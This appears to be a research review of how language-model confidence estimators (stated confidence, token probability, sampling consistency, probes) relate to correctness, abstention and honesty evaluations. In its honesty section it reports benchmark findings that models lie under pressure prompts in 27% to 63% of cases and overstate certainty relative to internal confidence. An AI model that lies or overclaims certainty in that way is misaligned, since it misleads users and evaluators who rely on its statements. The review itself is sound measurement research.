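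When the two possible answers are one token each, this result also applies to sampling consistency, because the share of samples that give an answer at temperature 1 estimates that answer's token probability. The study did not test hidden-state probes or stated confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues tested a later decision by showing Qwen its answer on the contrast task and telling it to withhold the answer unless it had at least a 60% chance of being right. Qwen withheld 87.7% of its answers, and its choices matched a simple threshold on the logit difference in 91.6% of cases. That is well above the 78% agreement expected by chance between two rules that each withhold 87.7% of answers. Qwen's later judgement therefore seems to draw heavily on the signal that produced the answer, as the first-order account predicts. Kumaran and colleagues allow for an additional second-stage evaluation. Their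 results and those on stated confidence could both be right if deciding whether to withhold an answer and stating confidence use different mixtures of signals.

### Shared information and separate readouts

These experiments suggest that the internal estimators share much of their information about correctness, but that stated confidence depends on an additional computation. The strongest evidence that stated confidence is separate comes from interventions on the model, such as the experiments at the line break, and the weakest comes from the angle between two probes.

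None of this establishes that one credence causes all the internal scores. No experiment here changed one internal quantity and then measured the output of a correctness probe, token probability and sampling consistency on the same open-ended questions.

Differences between models limit how far the results generalise, even among models of similar size. When Tran tested the frozen probe on questions outside its training data, its reading on persistent errors still rose clearly in Qwen2.5-7B (by 0.32 after the user asked again) and in Llama-3-8B (by 0.20). The rise in Qwen2-7B was too small to distinguish from zero, and the reading fell in Mistral-7B and Phi-4. Stated confidence fell over a conversation only in Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar studied only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their angle measurements come from one base model.

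The signal's location may also change when a model reasons before it answers. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiments at the line break on Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping worked as before, but replacing the state at the line break with an average had no effect. Information about stated confidence had built up across the written reasoning and was about as strong at the last reasoning token as at the line break, so the model could probably still retrieve it from the reasoning. In larger reasoning models, an intervention at a single position may therefore miss a signal that the estimators share.

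## Do the estimators predict correctness or the model's own choices?

Measures of one construct should relate to outside outcomes in the same pattern. Under the one-factor model, an estimator's correlation with any outcome y is

r(score, y) = λ · r(confidence, y)

as long as the estimator's own errors have nothing to do with y. Suppose a model's confidence correlates 0.40 with correctness and 0.60 with commitment, which is the model's later choice to stand by an answer. An estimator with a loading of 0.9 will correlate 0.36 and 0.54 with these outcomes, and one with a loading of 0.5 will correlate 0.20 and 0.30. The better estimator predicts both outcomes better. If one estimator is better at predicting correctness and the other at predicting commitment, a single factor can't explain the results.

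### Answering first and deciding later

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares how well stated confidence and token probability predict correctness and the model's own choices. The design comes from experiments in which a rodent judges a mixture of odours and then either waits for a possible reward or gives up and starts a new trial.

In the first phase, a model answered a question. In a separate request, it rated its confidence in that answer with one of ten labels, and the non-reasoning models also gave a number from 0 to 100. The first phase did not mention the choice that came in the second, when the model saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. The token-probability score, called calibrated log-probability, was usually the probability of the chosen option at a temperature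 fitted on separate questions.

Four non-reasoning models (Gemma 3, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Qwen 3) took two multiple-choice tests, SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro. Four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its reasoning mode) took those tests and two harder ones, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which asks for free-form answers. All the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones, but not by much. In the non-reasoning models the difference was 3 to 22 percentage points. Kumaran then computed

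decision–truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The gap averaged +0.16 for stated confidence across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating format. For log-probability, it was indistinguishable from zero across 23 combinations. The table shows the AUROCs used to calculate the gap for the non-reasoning models on SimpleQA, with ratings given as labels.

| Model | Stated confidence, correctness | Stated confidence, abstention | Log-probability, correctness | Log-probability, abstention |
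|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

In Gemma 4, log-probability predicts correctness better than stated confidence does, but stated confidence predicts abstention better, a pattern that a single factor can't produce. Qwen 3 shows the same pattern when it gives numbers instead of labels, with AUROCs of 0.63 for correctness and 0.88 for abstention. In GPT-4o, however, log-probability predicts both outcomes better than the labels do. GPT-4o's log-probability also has a gap of 0.10, and Gemma 3's has one of 0.14, so the gap varies somewhat between models even though its average is near zero.

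### Two accounts of the gap

The gap can be positive even when stated confidence measures only the chance of being right. The calibrated forecaster in the earlier example states only that chance, and its statements of 0.90 and 0.50 predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.74. If it withholds every answer rated below 0.70, the same statements predict abstention with an AUROC of 1. The gap is +0.26 because the threshold separates kept answers from withheld ones exactly, while correct and incorrect answers can receive the same score.

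Kumaran therefore compares two accounts of stated confidence:

Account 1: stated confidence = T + noise

Account 2: stated confidence = T + D

T is a signal about whether the answer is correct, and D is a separate readiness to commit, unrelated to correctness. In both accounts, the model abstains when its stated confidence is below a threshold, so both predict a positive gap.

To separate the accounts, Kumaran used log-probability as a stand-in for T. For each model and test, Kumaran fitted a straight line to predict stated confidence from log-probability and took the residual, the part of each rating that the line did not predict. Kumaran then did the reverse to find the part of log-probability that stated confidence did not predict. The table gives median AUROCs over the eight pairings of non-reasoning models and tests, again with labels.

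| What remains of | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without its overlap with log-probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Log-probability, without its overlap with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

According to Kumaran, if Account 1 were right, the remainder of stated confidence would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor abstention. This remainder does predict abstention, so Kumaran favours Account 2. The two remainders differ clearly only in how well they predict correctness. Averaged over the eight pairings, the remainder of stated confidence predicted abstention slightly better than the remainder of log-probability did, but the difference was not reliable (p = 0.23).

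### Does the residual test separate the accounts?

In Kumaran's version of Account 1, the model applies its threshold to the noisy rating, so it is more likely to give an answer whose rating is too high by chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, noise makes up a tenth of the variance in stated confidence, and the model abstains on half of the questions, then the noise alone predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.50. This is almost exactly the observed result. Account 1 predicts an uninformative remainder only if the noise affects the rating but not the decision.

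The result shows that stated confidence and the later decision share a component that log-probability lacks and that has little to do with correctness. This component could be a readiness to commit. It could also be error in the model's own estimate of correctness. Someone who misremembers a capital city, for example, will both feel sure of the answer and stand by it. On SimpleQA, 76% to 84% of the non-reasoning models' errors were the decoy most similar to the right answer, so the questions offered plausible but misleading evidence. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate of correctness can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence, and describes stated confidence as "a behaviour-facing confidence signal".

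Changing the stakes could help distinguish a mistaken estimate of correctness from a readiness to commit to an answer. If a researcher announced a large penalty for wrong answers before asking for the rating, a rating that reflects readiness to commit should fall, while one that only estimates correctness should stay the same. Kumaran varied the caution in the abstention prompt, which changed GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA from 72% to 35%. However, the ratings came from the first phase, so this change could not affect them.

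Log-probability is also an imperfect stand-in for T, so the remainder of stated confidence should still contain some evidence about correctness, which should push its AUROC for correctness above 0.5. Kumaran replies that log-probability only needs to capture most of the information about correctness in stated confidence, and that the ratings added a median of only 2% of the explained variance in correctness. Controlling for question difficulty on SimpleQA also barely changed how well the remainder predicted abstention.

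In several pairings, the remainder of stated confidence was *negatively* related to correctness. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, its AUROC was 0.41. Kumaran treats this reversal as the strongest evidence against Account 1, because leftover evidence about correctness should point the other way. But subtraction can create a reversal, which statisticians call a suppression effect. Suppose truth T, familiarity F and noise N are independent and have equal variances:

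log-probability = T + F

stated confidence = F + N

The best-fitting line has a slope of ½, so the remainder of stated confidence is

F + N − ½(T + F) = ½F + N − ½T

Truth now has a negative sign, although the ratings were unrelated to truth. A value below 0.5 is therefore consistent with ratings that are unrelated to correctness, and doesn't show that they are negatively related to it.

The comparison is weaker for reasoning models. Such a model has usually chosen its answer during its written reasoning, so the final answer token has a probability close to 1. Kumaran instead read the log-probabilities near the end of the reasoning, but on SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro the top option's average probability there was already above 0.99. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than log-probability in four of the seven pairings of model and test where both were available. Log-probability is therefore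 a poor stand-in for T in these models, as Kumaran acknowledges. The positive gap for stated confidence replicated in 15 of 16 pairings.

### Two looks at the same answer

The rating prompt and the abstention prompt both show the model its earlier answer and ask it to judge that answer, whereas log-probability is measured when the model picks an option. Stated confidence and commitment could therefore agree partly because of shared method variance. For example, a displayed answer might look suspicious next to the other options, which would lower the rating and make abstention more likely even if the model had picked that answer with high probability.

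Kumaran argues that log-probability could have shown the same gap but did not, so the gap is not a general property of confidence scores. This is true, but log-probability was also the only score that did not involve a second look. P(True) would be a useful addition because it is a token probability that does involve a second look. If its gap were as large as that of stated confidence, the second look would be the likely cause, and if it had no gap, the act of reporting would be the more likely cause.

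Kumaran also examined the hidden state just after the displayed answer, where earlier experiments had located the signal behind stated confidence. The prompt did not mention abstention. In Gemma 4, a probe at that position predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness at 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53. Gemma 3 gave similar results after the answer, at 0.95 and 0.64.

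So the information that determines the choice is mostly present before the model is asked to choose. The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is less informative, because the same network later produces the choice from almost the same text, without random sampling, whereas correctness depends on facts the network may not contain. Even a model that chose purely by its best estimate of the truth would probably show a large difference. Kumaran also notes that the two probes' weights are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01, but orthogonal probes can have highly correlated readings.

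Steering gives more direct evidence. Kumaran built a steering direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4, much as in the line-break experiments, then removed the part parallel to a matching direction for log-probability. Steering toward low confidence while the model was deciding whether to answer made it abstain more often. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only 15% of questions without steering. The log-probability direction also shifted abstention after the part parallel to stated confidence was removed, so the decision responds to both. Kumaran did not try to separate the two directions in Gemma 3 because they were so similar (cosine about 0.80).

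### Does confidence cause abstention?

An earlier experiment partly answers the objection about shared method. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, abstention was a fifth option on the question itself, so the model decided without seeing its previous answer. In all four models tested, adding stated confidence to log-probability still improved predictions of abstention. Seeing the same displayed answer twice therefore can't explain the whole link between stated confidence and commitment, although it could still explain some of the larger gap in Kumaran's design.

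GPT-4o, the main model in that study, abstained on 57% of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o's log-probability from an earlier run without the fifth option predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, subject matter or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text did. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its calibrated log-probability was about 77%.

To test for causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. Using a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible pathways, the researchers attributed 67% of the change to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned a given level of confidence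 into a decision.

The choice of steering direction weakens this evidence. The researchers compared 25 questions on which the best answer was far more probable than abstention with 25 on which the margin was small. If a model always picks its most probable option, that margin almost determines whether it abstains. Increasing the margin should therefore reduce abstention whether or not the direction is related to confidence in being right. The main pathway in the mediation analysis is also a change in this margin. Accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59% when the model answered a third of all questions to 54% when it answered 93%, so the extra abstentions were not well targeted at wrong answers. Kumaran's later steering experiment avoids this circularity because its direction comes from ratings the model gave before abstention was an option.

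The researchers also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose and less often when its earlier log-probability was high, so it combined the instruction with something related to confidence. It did not follow the rule literally, since with a log-probability of 80% it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 seldom abstained under the same wording, and the researchers tried 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. Whether a model answers therefore depends on the wording of the request as well as on its confidence.

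The study also includes the closest available test of a correctness probe. A probe trained on Gemma 3's hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.59. Once stated confidence and log-probability were accounted for, the remaining information in the probe predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.51, which is about chance. The probe was too weak to add much information, so this result does not show how a good correctness probe would behave.

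### When models act against their confidence

If stated confidence reflects a general readiness to commit, it should predict other actions. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in three settings.

| Setting | What the model did | Consistent behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Betting | Bet on 366 forecasting questions after seeing market odds | Bets on the side that the market underrates, judged by the model's own confidence |
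| Search | Answered 400 trivia questions with the option of using a search tool described as reliable | Searches more often when its confidence is low |
| User challenge | Responded to a user who called its answer incorrect | Keeps its answer more often when its confidence is high |

Under standard decision theory, a model should bet on "yes" when the probability it gives an event, p, is higher than the market's probability, m. With logarithmic utility, it should stake a share (p − m) / (1 − m) of its money, which is 13% when p is 0.35 and m is 0.25. The models' bets matched the side implied by their elicited confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the opposite side in a majority of cases. Nearly all the models had chosen the right side in a practice bet on a fair coin, so misunderstanding the betting rules was not the main obstacle.

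Seeing the market's odds could reasonably change a model's estimate, but moving part of the way towards the odds would shrink its bet without changing the side. A fresh estimate could change the side, especially when p and m are close. For example, a model that first states 0.50 against a market at 0.45 and later arrives at 0.40 would switch sides after a change of only ten points. The models' bets under two different utility functions agreed about 90% of the time, so the models may have acted on a fairly stable estimate that differed from the one they gave when asked directly. Smolin and Wilder, by contrast, found that capable models' stated probabilities predicted their bets and other decisions well, but the prompts in that study supplied the facts of each case, which leaves less room for a second estimate to differ.

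For the other two settings, Pal and colleagues divided the answers into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between confidence and the rate of consistent behaviour, where 1 means perfect consistency. In the search setting, the correlations were mostly positive but well below 1. They were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's probability of "True".

This contrasts with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts commitment well. Differences in the models and statistics could explain some of the contrast. Another difference is that Kumaran's models judged an answer in front of them both when they rated their confidence and when they decided whether to commit, whereas the models in the search setting saw only the question when they decided whether to search. If ratings predict behaviour best when the decision resembles the rating task, then whatever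 the ratings share with commitment is at least partly specific to the rating task.

Pal and colleagues report average consistency scores, across everything they tested, of 0.61 for sampling consistency, 0.47 for the probability of "True" and 0.36 for stated confidence. These averages cover different experiments and can't be used to rank the estimators. They tested stated confidence only in the betting and search settings, and sampling consistency only in the user challenges, which paired three open models with four datasets. On those 12 pairings, sampling consistency averaged 0.61 and the probability of "True" averaged 0.41. Yet each did better on six pairings, and the difference comes mainly from a few strongly negative scores for the probability of "True". Sampling consistency may also have a built-in advantage here, because a challenge prompts the model to answer again and sampling consistency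 already measures how often another attempt gives the same answer.

Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across the experiments, consistency had an average rank correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task accuracy. Asking the open models to end their first reply with a percentage raised the consistency of their later behaviour with sampling consistency by 0.19, possibly because the model can refer back to the written percentage when the user objects. Pal and colleagues conclude that the estimators probably don't all measure one underlying quantity. They leave open how much of the inconsistency comes from poor estimators and how much from models that have no fixed confidence to act on.

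### Where probes and sampling consistency belong

None of these three studies reports a decision–truth gap for a correctness probe or for sampling consistency. For one-token answers, the share of temperature-1 samples that choose an option estimates that option's probability, so it should behave much like log-probability. This reasoning doesn't extend to free-form answers, or to reasoning models, where each sample contains a new chain of reasoning. Log-probability is also least useful in those cases.

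A correctness probe should predict correctness better than it predicts the model's choices, since it is trained only on correctness. It could still predict commitment well if the hidden-state features that indicate a correct answer also influence whether the model keeps it. A small extension of Kumaran's experiment would test this by scoring the same free-form answers with a probe, sampling consistency, P(True) and stated confidence, then computing each score's AUROC for correctness and for abstention. If only stated confidence and P(True) had a large gap between the two AUROCs, the internal estimators would divide according to whether the model re-examines its answer. If sampling consistency also had a large gap, that explanation would fail, because sampling doesn't give the model its earlier answer.

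## Does the choice of estimator change a verdict on honesty?

Researchers use the word "honesty" for at least three tests, which compare a model's statement with different things.

| Test | What the evaluator compares the statement with | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The model's answer to a neutral question | The model names Canberra in reply to a neutral question, but Sydney when its instructions reward that answer |
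| Faithfulness | An estimate of the model's internal confidence | The model writes "definitely Canberra", but four of its ten sampled answers name Sydney |
| Calibration | How often the model's answers are correct | The model states 95% for answers that are right 60% of the time |

A model can pass one test and fail another. For example, suppose a model learned in training that Sydney is the capital of Australia and always gives that answer with complete certainty. It passes the contradiction test but fails the calibration test. It also passes the faithfulness test if the reference is sampling consistency.

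### Contradiction with a neutral answer

*The MASK Benchmark* defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples contains a proposition, the correct answer, a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to assert something false, and neutral questions about the same proposition. The evaluator records what the model says under pressure, then asks the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two indirect questions. A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the neutral answers conflict, the benchmark records that the model has no belief about the proposition, and nothing it says under pressure counts as a lie. Evasive replies don't count as lies either.

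Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. Across a larger set of 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. A test of accuracy would therefore have ranked many of these models in nearly the opposite order to a test of honesty. The automated verdicts matched hand labels in 86% of 150 cases.

MASK's consistency check works somewhat like a confidence estimator, although MASK doesn't need one. If a model answers "yes" with probability g each time, independently, the probability that its three answers to neutral prompts all agree is g³ + (1 − g)³. This is 0.73 when g is 0.9 and only 0.28 when g is 0.6, so MASK will often record no belief for an unsure model. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so missing beliefs raise it.

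The benchmark also does not account for degrees of certainty. A model with 60% confidence in Canberra that writes "definitely Canberra" passes, because its neutral answer is also Canberra. Catching that overstatement requires a measure of the model's confidence.

### The faithfulness score

Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva introduced the usual score for this in 2024. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, split a response into N assertions and have a judge model rate how certain the wording of each one sounds, from 0 to 1. The score for the response is

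F = 1 − (1/N) · Σ |expressed certainty − internal confidence|

Suppose a model writes "It's almost certainly Canberra", and the judge rates this at 0.90. A second model with the same internal scores writes "It may well be Canberra", which the judge rates at 0.50. The table shows each model's faithfulness under three estimates of internal confidence. The last two are the sampling share and the string probability from the Canberra example.

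| Internal confidence | Faithfulness at certainty 0.90 | Faithfulness at certainty 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The first of the two models is perfectly faithful according to one estimator and badly overconfident according to another. The choice of estimator also determines which model looks more honest.

To score a whole dataset, Liu and colleagues sort the responses into ten bins by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and average the bins. This stops a model that is usually confident from getting a high score just by always sounding certain. If all ten bins contain responses, a model that always sounds completely certain gets about 0.50.

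By the same arithmetic, a model whose wording always rates 0.50 would score 0.75, although a reader couldn't use its hedges to judge which answers to trust. None of the 16 models that Liu and colleagues tested exceeded 0.72 on any of the ten datasets in their main benchmark, even with the best of five prompts for each. The score therefore measures how close two numbers are, but gives little information about whether they rise and fall together.

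### Three estimators on the same reasoning

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the same written reasoning with three estimators. They tested seven models, five of them trained to reason at length, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, expert questions from many fields, legal reasoning and short mystery stories. They report results from all three estimators for two models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B. Each combination of model, dataset and prompt covered 756 to 1,000 questions.

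They split the reasoning into steps at blank lines and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how certain each step sounded. Its ratings correlated 0.88 with human ratings for short answers containing a hedge, but only 0.63 for longer texts. The three estimators then scored the steps:

- **DeepConf** looks at the five most likely tokens at each position. It averages their negative log-probabilities, which gives a high number when the alternatives to the top token are very unlikely, and divides by 8.
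- **Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC)** averages the probabilities of the tokens in a step and mixes the result with the score of the step before. It uses hidden states to choose which tokens to include.
- **Sampling consistency** gives the model the question and all earlier steps, draws ten continuations, and counts how many a small judge model finds consistent with the original step. To save computation, it covers at most 20 steps.

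The table shows averages over the five datasets, using the ordinary prompt. For the faithfulness rows, Gani and colleagues modified the binned average to cover only the confidence range that occurs in the data.

| | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.499 | 0.585 |
| Expressed certainty | 0.717 | 0.628 |
| Internal confidence, RCC | 0.730 | 0.813 |
| Internal confidence, DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.694 |
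| Internal confidence, sampling | 0.682 | 0.760 |
| Faithfulness, RCC | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Faithfulness, DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Faithfulness, sampling | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B scores as more faithful than QwQ-32B under RCC and DeepConf, but less faithful under sampling. The two models' scores differ by only 0.014 to 0.037, whereas switching from DeepConf to sampling changes the score by 0.124 for DeepSeek-R1-8B and 0.085 for QwQ-32B.

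The measured direction of the error also depends on the estimator. According to RCC, the models sounded less certain than they were in 65% of cases and more certain in 27%. According to sampling, the two errors were about equally common, at 46% and 45%.

On one legal question, QwQ-32B correctly answered that a sentence did not overrule an earlier court decision. Its reasoning had an average certainty of 0.565. For the same wording, internal confidence was 0.676 and faithfulness 0.870 with DeepConf, 0.726 and 0.747 with RCC, and 0.880 and 0.615 with sampling.

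### Are the differences only differences of scale?

DeepConf's output is not a probability, and Gani and colleagues chose its divisor of 8 based on the values they saw in preliminary experiments. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the score is 0.46, so to be faithful to this estimator, a model would have to express a certainty of 0.46 in a word it was 96% likely to write. The score reaches 0.92 only when the top token has a probability of 0.9996 and the next four have 0.0001 each.

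Changing the divisor can change the verdict. On the legal question, dividing by 6 would raise DeepConf's confidence from 0.676 to about 0.90, above the sampling score, and dividing by 10 would lower it to about 0.54, slightly below the model's expressed certainty. (These figures ignore any values that reach the upper limit of 1.)

One of the paper's main conclusions depends on the choice of estimator. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning traces and concluded that this training makes models less faithful. The table shows the result for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, with a rough recalculation in the last row.

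| | Before reasoning training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed certainty | 0.804 | 0.463 |
| RCC confidence | 0.841 | 0.888 |
| DeepConf confidence, divided by 8 | 0.739 | 0.787 |
| DeepConf confidence, divided by 10 | 0.591 | 0.630 |

With a divisor of 8, the gap between average certainty and average DeepConf confidence grows from 0.07 to 0.32 after training. With a divisor of 10, it shrinks from 0.21 to 0.17, so the trained model looks slightly better matched. The same rough calculation reverses the result in the other three comparisons of this kind. RCC has no such divisor, and its gap grows from 0.04 to 0.43. Whatever the scale, the model sounded much less certain after training, while neither internal score fell.

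The width of an estimator's range matters as well as its average. DeepSeek-R1-8B's average certainty is closer to its average sampling score than to its average DeepConf score, yet its faithfulness is much lower under sampling. Suppose a model's wording always rates 0.70, so it doesn't track the estimator's scores. The model scores 0.95 on the modified average if the estimator's scores run from 0.60 to 0.80, but 0.79 if they run from 0.20 to 1.00.

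Random error widens the range of sampling scores more than that of DeepConf or RCC scores. If the true share for a step is 0.7 and the model expresses a certainty of 0.7, an estimate from ten samples will miss it by 0.11 on average, so a perfectly faithful model would score only 0.89. DeepConf averages over all the tokens in a step, and RCC smooths its scores from one step to the next, so both vary less.

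Rank correlations avoid most of these problems, because changing the divisor doesn't change the order of the scores unless some of them reach the limits. Gani and colleagues computed the correlation between expressed certainty and each estimator, averaged over models, datasets and prompts. For whole reasoning traces, the correlation was 0.631 with DeepConf and 0.104 with sampling. For individual steps, it was 0.445 with DeepConf, 0.210 with RCC and 0.163 with sampling. Scale can't explain differences this large, so the estimators do differ in which pieces of reasoning they rate as deserving confident wording.

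### What the correlations can establish

Suppose one underlying confidence drives both estimators and is their only link to expressed certainty. The sampling score's loading on that confidence would then be 0.104 / 0.631 = 0.16 times DeepConf's. Since no loading can exceed 1, confidence would explain at most 3% of the variance in the sampling scores. Either sampling consistency barely measures confidence in long reasoning, or DeepConf correlates with expressed certainty for some reason besides confidence.

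DeepConf and the certainty ratings are both computed from the wording of the same text. A calculation such as "12 × 4 = 48" is predictable and contains no hedges, while a sentence that starts "Wait, maybe" could continue in many ways and sounds unsure. The two scores would therefore correlate whatever the model's internal confidence in its answer, so DeepConf's higher correlation with the ratings is no reason to prefer it as the reference for honesty.

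The sampling estimator has a different weakness. It measures whether the model would take a similar next step. One question was where a pilot would look for a logbook that a colleague had moved. QwQ-32B gave the wrong place after three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1.000, while DeepSeek-R1-8B gave the right place after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535. A long deliberation can continue in many ways, so its steps can be hard to reproduce even if the model is sure of its conclusion.

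Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal that is independent of the estimator. Testing this would require the correlations among the estimators, which the paper does not report. The estimators' correlations with expressed certainty barely constrain those values. If DeepConf correlates 0.631 with expressed certainty and sampling correlates 0.104, their correlation with each other could be anything from −0.71 to 0.84.

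The three methods are also less independent than their labels suggest. Gani and colleagues describe RCC as a probe of the model's representations, but it isn't trained to predict correctness or anything else. It uses the hidden states only to select which token probabilities to average. RCC and DeepConf therefore both come from the model's next-token probabilities, and the experiment includes no trained hidden-state probe.

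One verdict did hold whichever of the three estimators served as the reference. Prompts that asked the models to express their uncertainty faithfully barely changed average faithfulness.

### Which reference other researchers use

Most work on faithfulness uses sampling consistency alone. Liu and colleagues compare expressed certainty with agreement among 20 further responses. They generate the responses with beam search, which looks for the most probable sequences instead of drawing at random, so the share that agrees does not estimate how often the model would give the answer.

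They chose sampling consistency partly because it is well established, and partly because other estimators agreed poorly with expressed certainty in preliminary experiments. The second reason is circular in a test of honesty. If evaluators pick the internal measure that best matches the certainty models express, models will look more faithful than they would with a measure chosen on other grounds.

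The table compares their scores for four models on PopQA questions, without any request to express uncertainty.

| Model | Sampling consistency | Sequence probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The lowest figures probably reflect how the score treats empty bins. If each response makes one assertion and every bin contains responses, the ten-bin average can't fall below 0.2, even when the model always expresses the least faithful certainty possible. A value of 0.01 is possible only if most bins are empty and count as zero. Gani and colleagues changed the formula because of this problem. So the table shows that the choice of estimator changes the published score, but it doesn't show how well each estimator matches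 the models' wording.

A model might use "probably" for answers that people would call nearly certain, and a judge trained on human usage would then rate its expressed certainty too low. To avoid this, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, interpreted each hedge according to how the model itself used it. For each model, they averaged the sampling consistency of the sentences containing a given hedge, then checked whether that average held on other questions.

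For the 13 models Liu and Cohan tested, the average error was 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. Most models appeared to rank their hedges consistently across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. With their method, the verdict no longer depends on human usage, but it still depends on sampling consistency.

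In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue that current confidence scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for models to avoid errors by declining to answer. In their simulation, a model is wrong 25% of the time and has a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They propose that models answer anyway and hedge in proportion to their internal uncertainty, which they call a form of honesty.

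Yona and colleagues take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, which makes sampling consistency the right estimator by definition. But if post-training makes a model repeat one answer every time, a claim of certainty in that answer counts as faithful even if the model's credence is only 0.80. Users will also usually take "I am confident" as a claim about the answer's truth. Yona and colleagues recognise the first problem and call for training methods that preserve the uncertainty signals of base models.

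Other researchers use internal confidence only as a step towards accuracy. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines honesty as reporting a confidence that equals the probability of a correct response. Its dataset, HonestyBench, has over 560,000 training questions. For each of three models, it records how many of 20 sampled answers agree with the model's most likely answer and how many are correct. The method first trains an added output to predict agreement, then adjusts it with as few as 1,000 questions labelled for correctness. This achieved about 98% of the performance of using all the correctness labels.

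The second stage can make a model less faithful by the standard of the first. Suppose 80% of a model's samples agree on an answer, but such answers are right only 60% of the time. After calibration, the model should ideally report 60% confidence. That report would be perfectly honest by HonestyBench's measure, but its faithfulness score, measured against sampling, would be 0.80.

Laboratories appear to rely more on the contradiction and accuracy tests. The honesty section of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview includes tests for factual hallucinations in English and other languages, false premises in questions, hallucinations about the input, and MASK. The tests for factual hallucinations compare answers with the facts, and MASK compares them with the model's own neutral answers. Judging by their titles, none of these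 tests compares expressed certainty with token probabilities, hidden states or repeated samples. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic's definition of honesty includes calibration, meaning the model expresses appropriate uncertainty and doesn't guess when its confidence is low. Checking directly whether a model guesses when its confidence is low would require a measure of that confidence.

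## What should an honesty evaluation do when the estimators disagree?

When the estimators disagree, an evaluator testing a model's faithfulness can choose one, average them, fit a latent score that allows for error, report a verdict for each, or give a verdict only where they all agree. The choice can change the result by a factor of four or more.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer. The evaluator flags an answer as an overclaim if the stated confidence exceeds an estimator's score by more than 0.20. Sampling consistency flags 20 answers, token probability 45 and a correctness probe 30, with this overlap:

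| Estimators that flag the answer | Answers |
|---|---|
| All three | 12 |
| Token probability and probe | 10 |
| Sampling and token probability | 4 |
| Sampling and probe | 2 |
| Token probability only | 19 |
| Probe only | 6 |
| Sampling only | 2 |
| None | 45 |

The overclaim rate is 12% if all three estimators have to flag an answer and 55% if one is enough.

| Option | Result for the 100 answers | Structure it assumes |
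|---|---|---|
| Choose one estimator | 20%, 45% or 30% | One factor, if the estimator stands for confidence in general; otherwise none |
| Average the scores | Somewhere from 12% to 55% | One factor plus method factors, or an index with no common cause |
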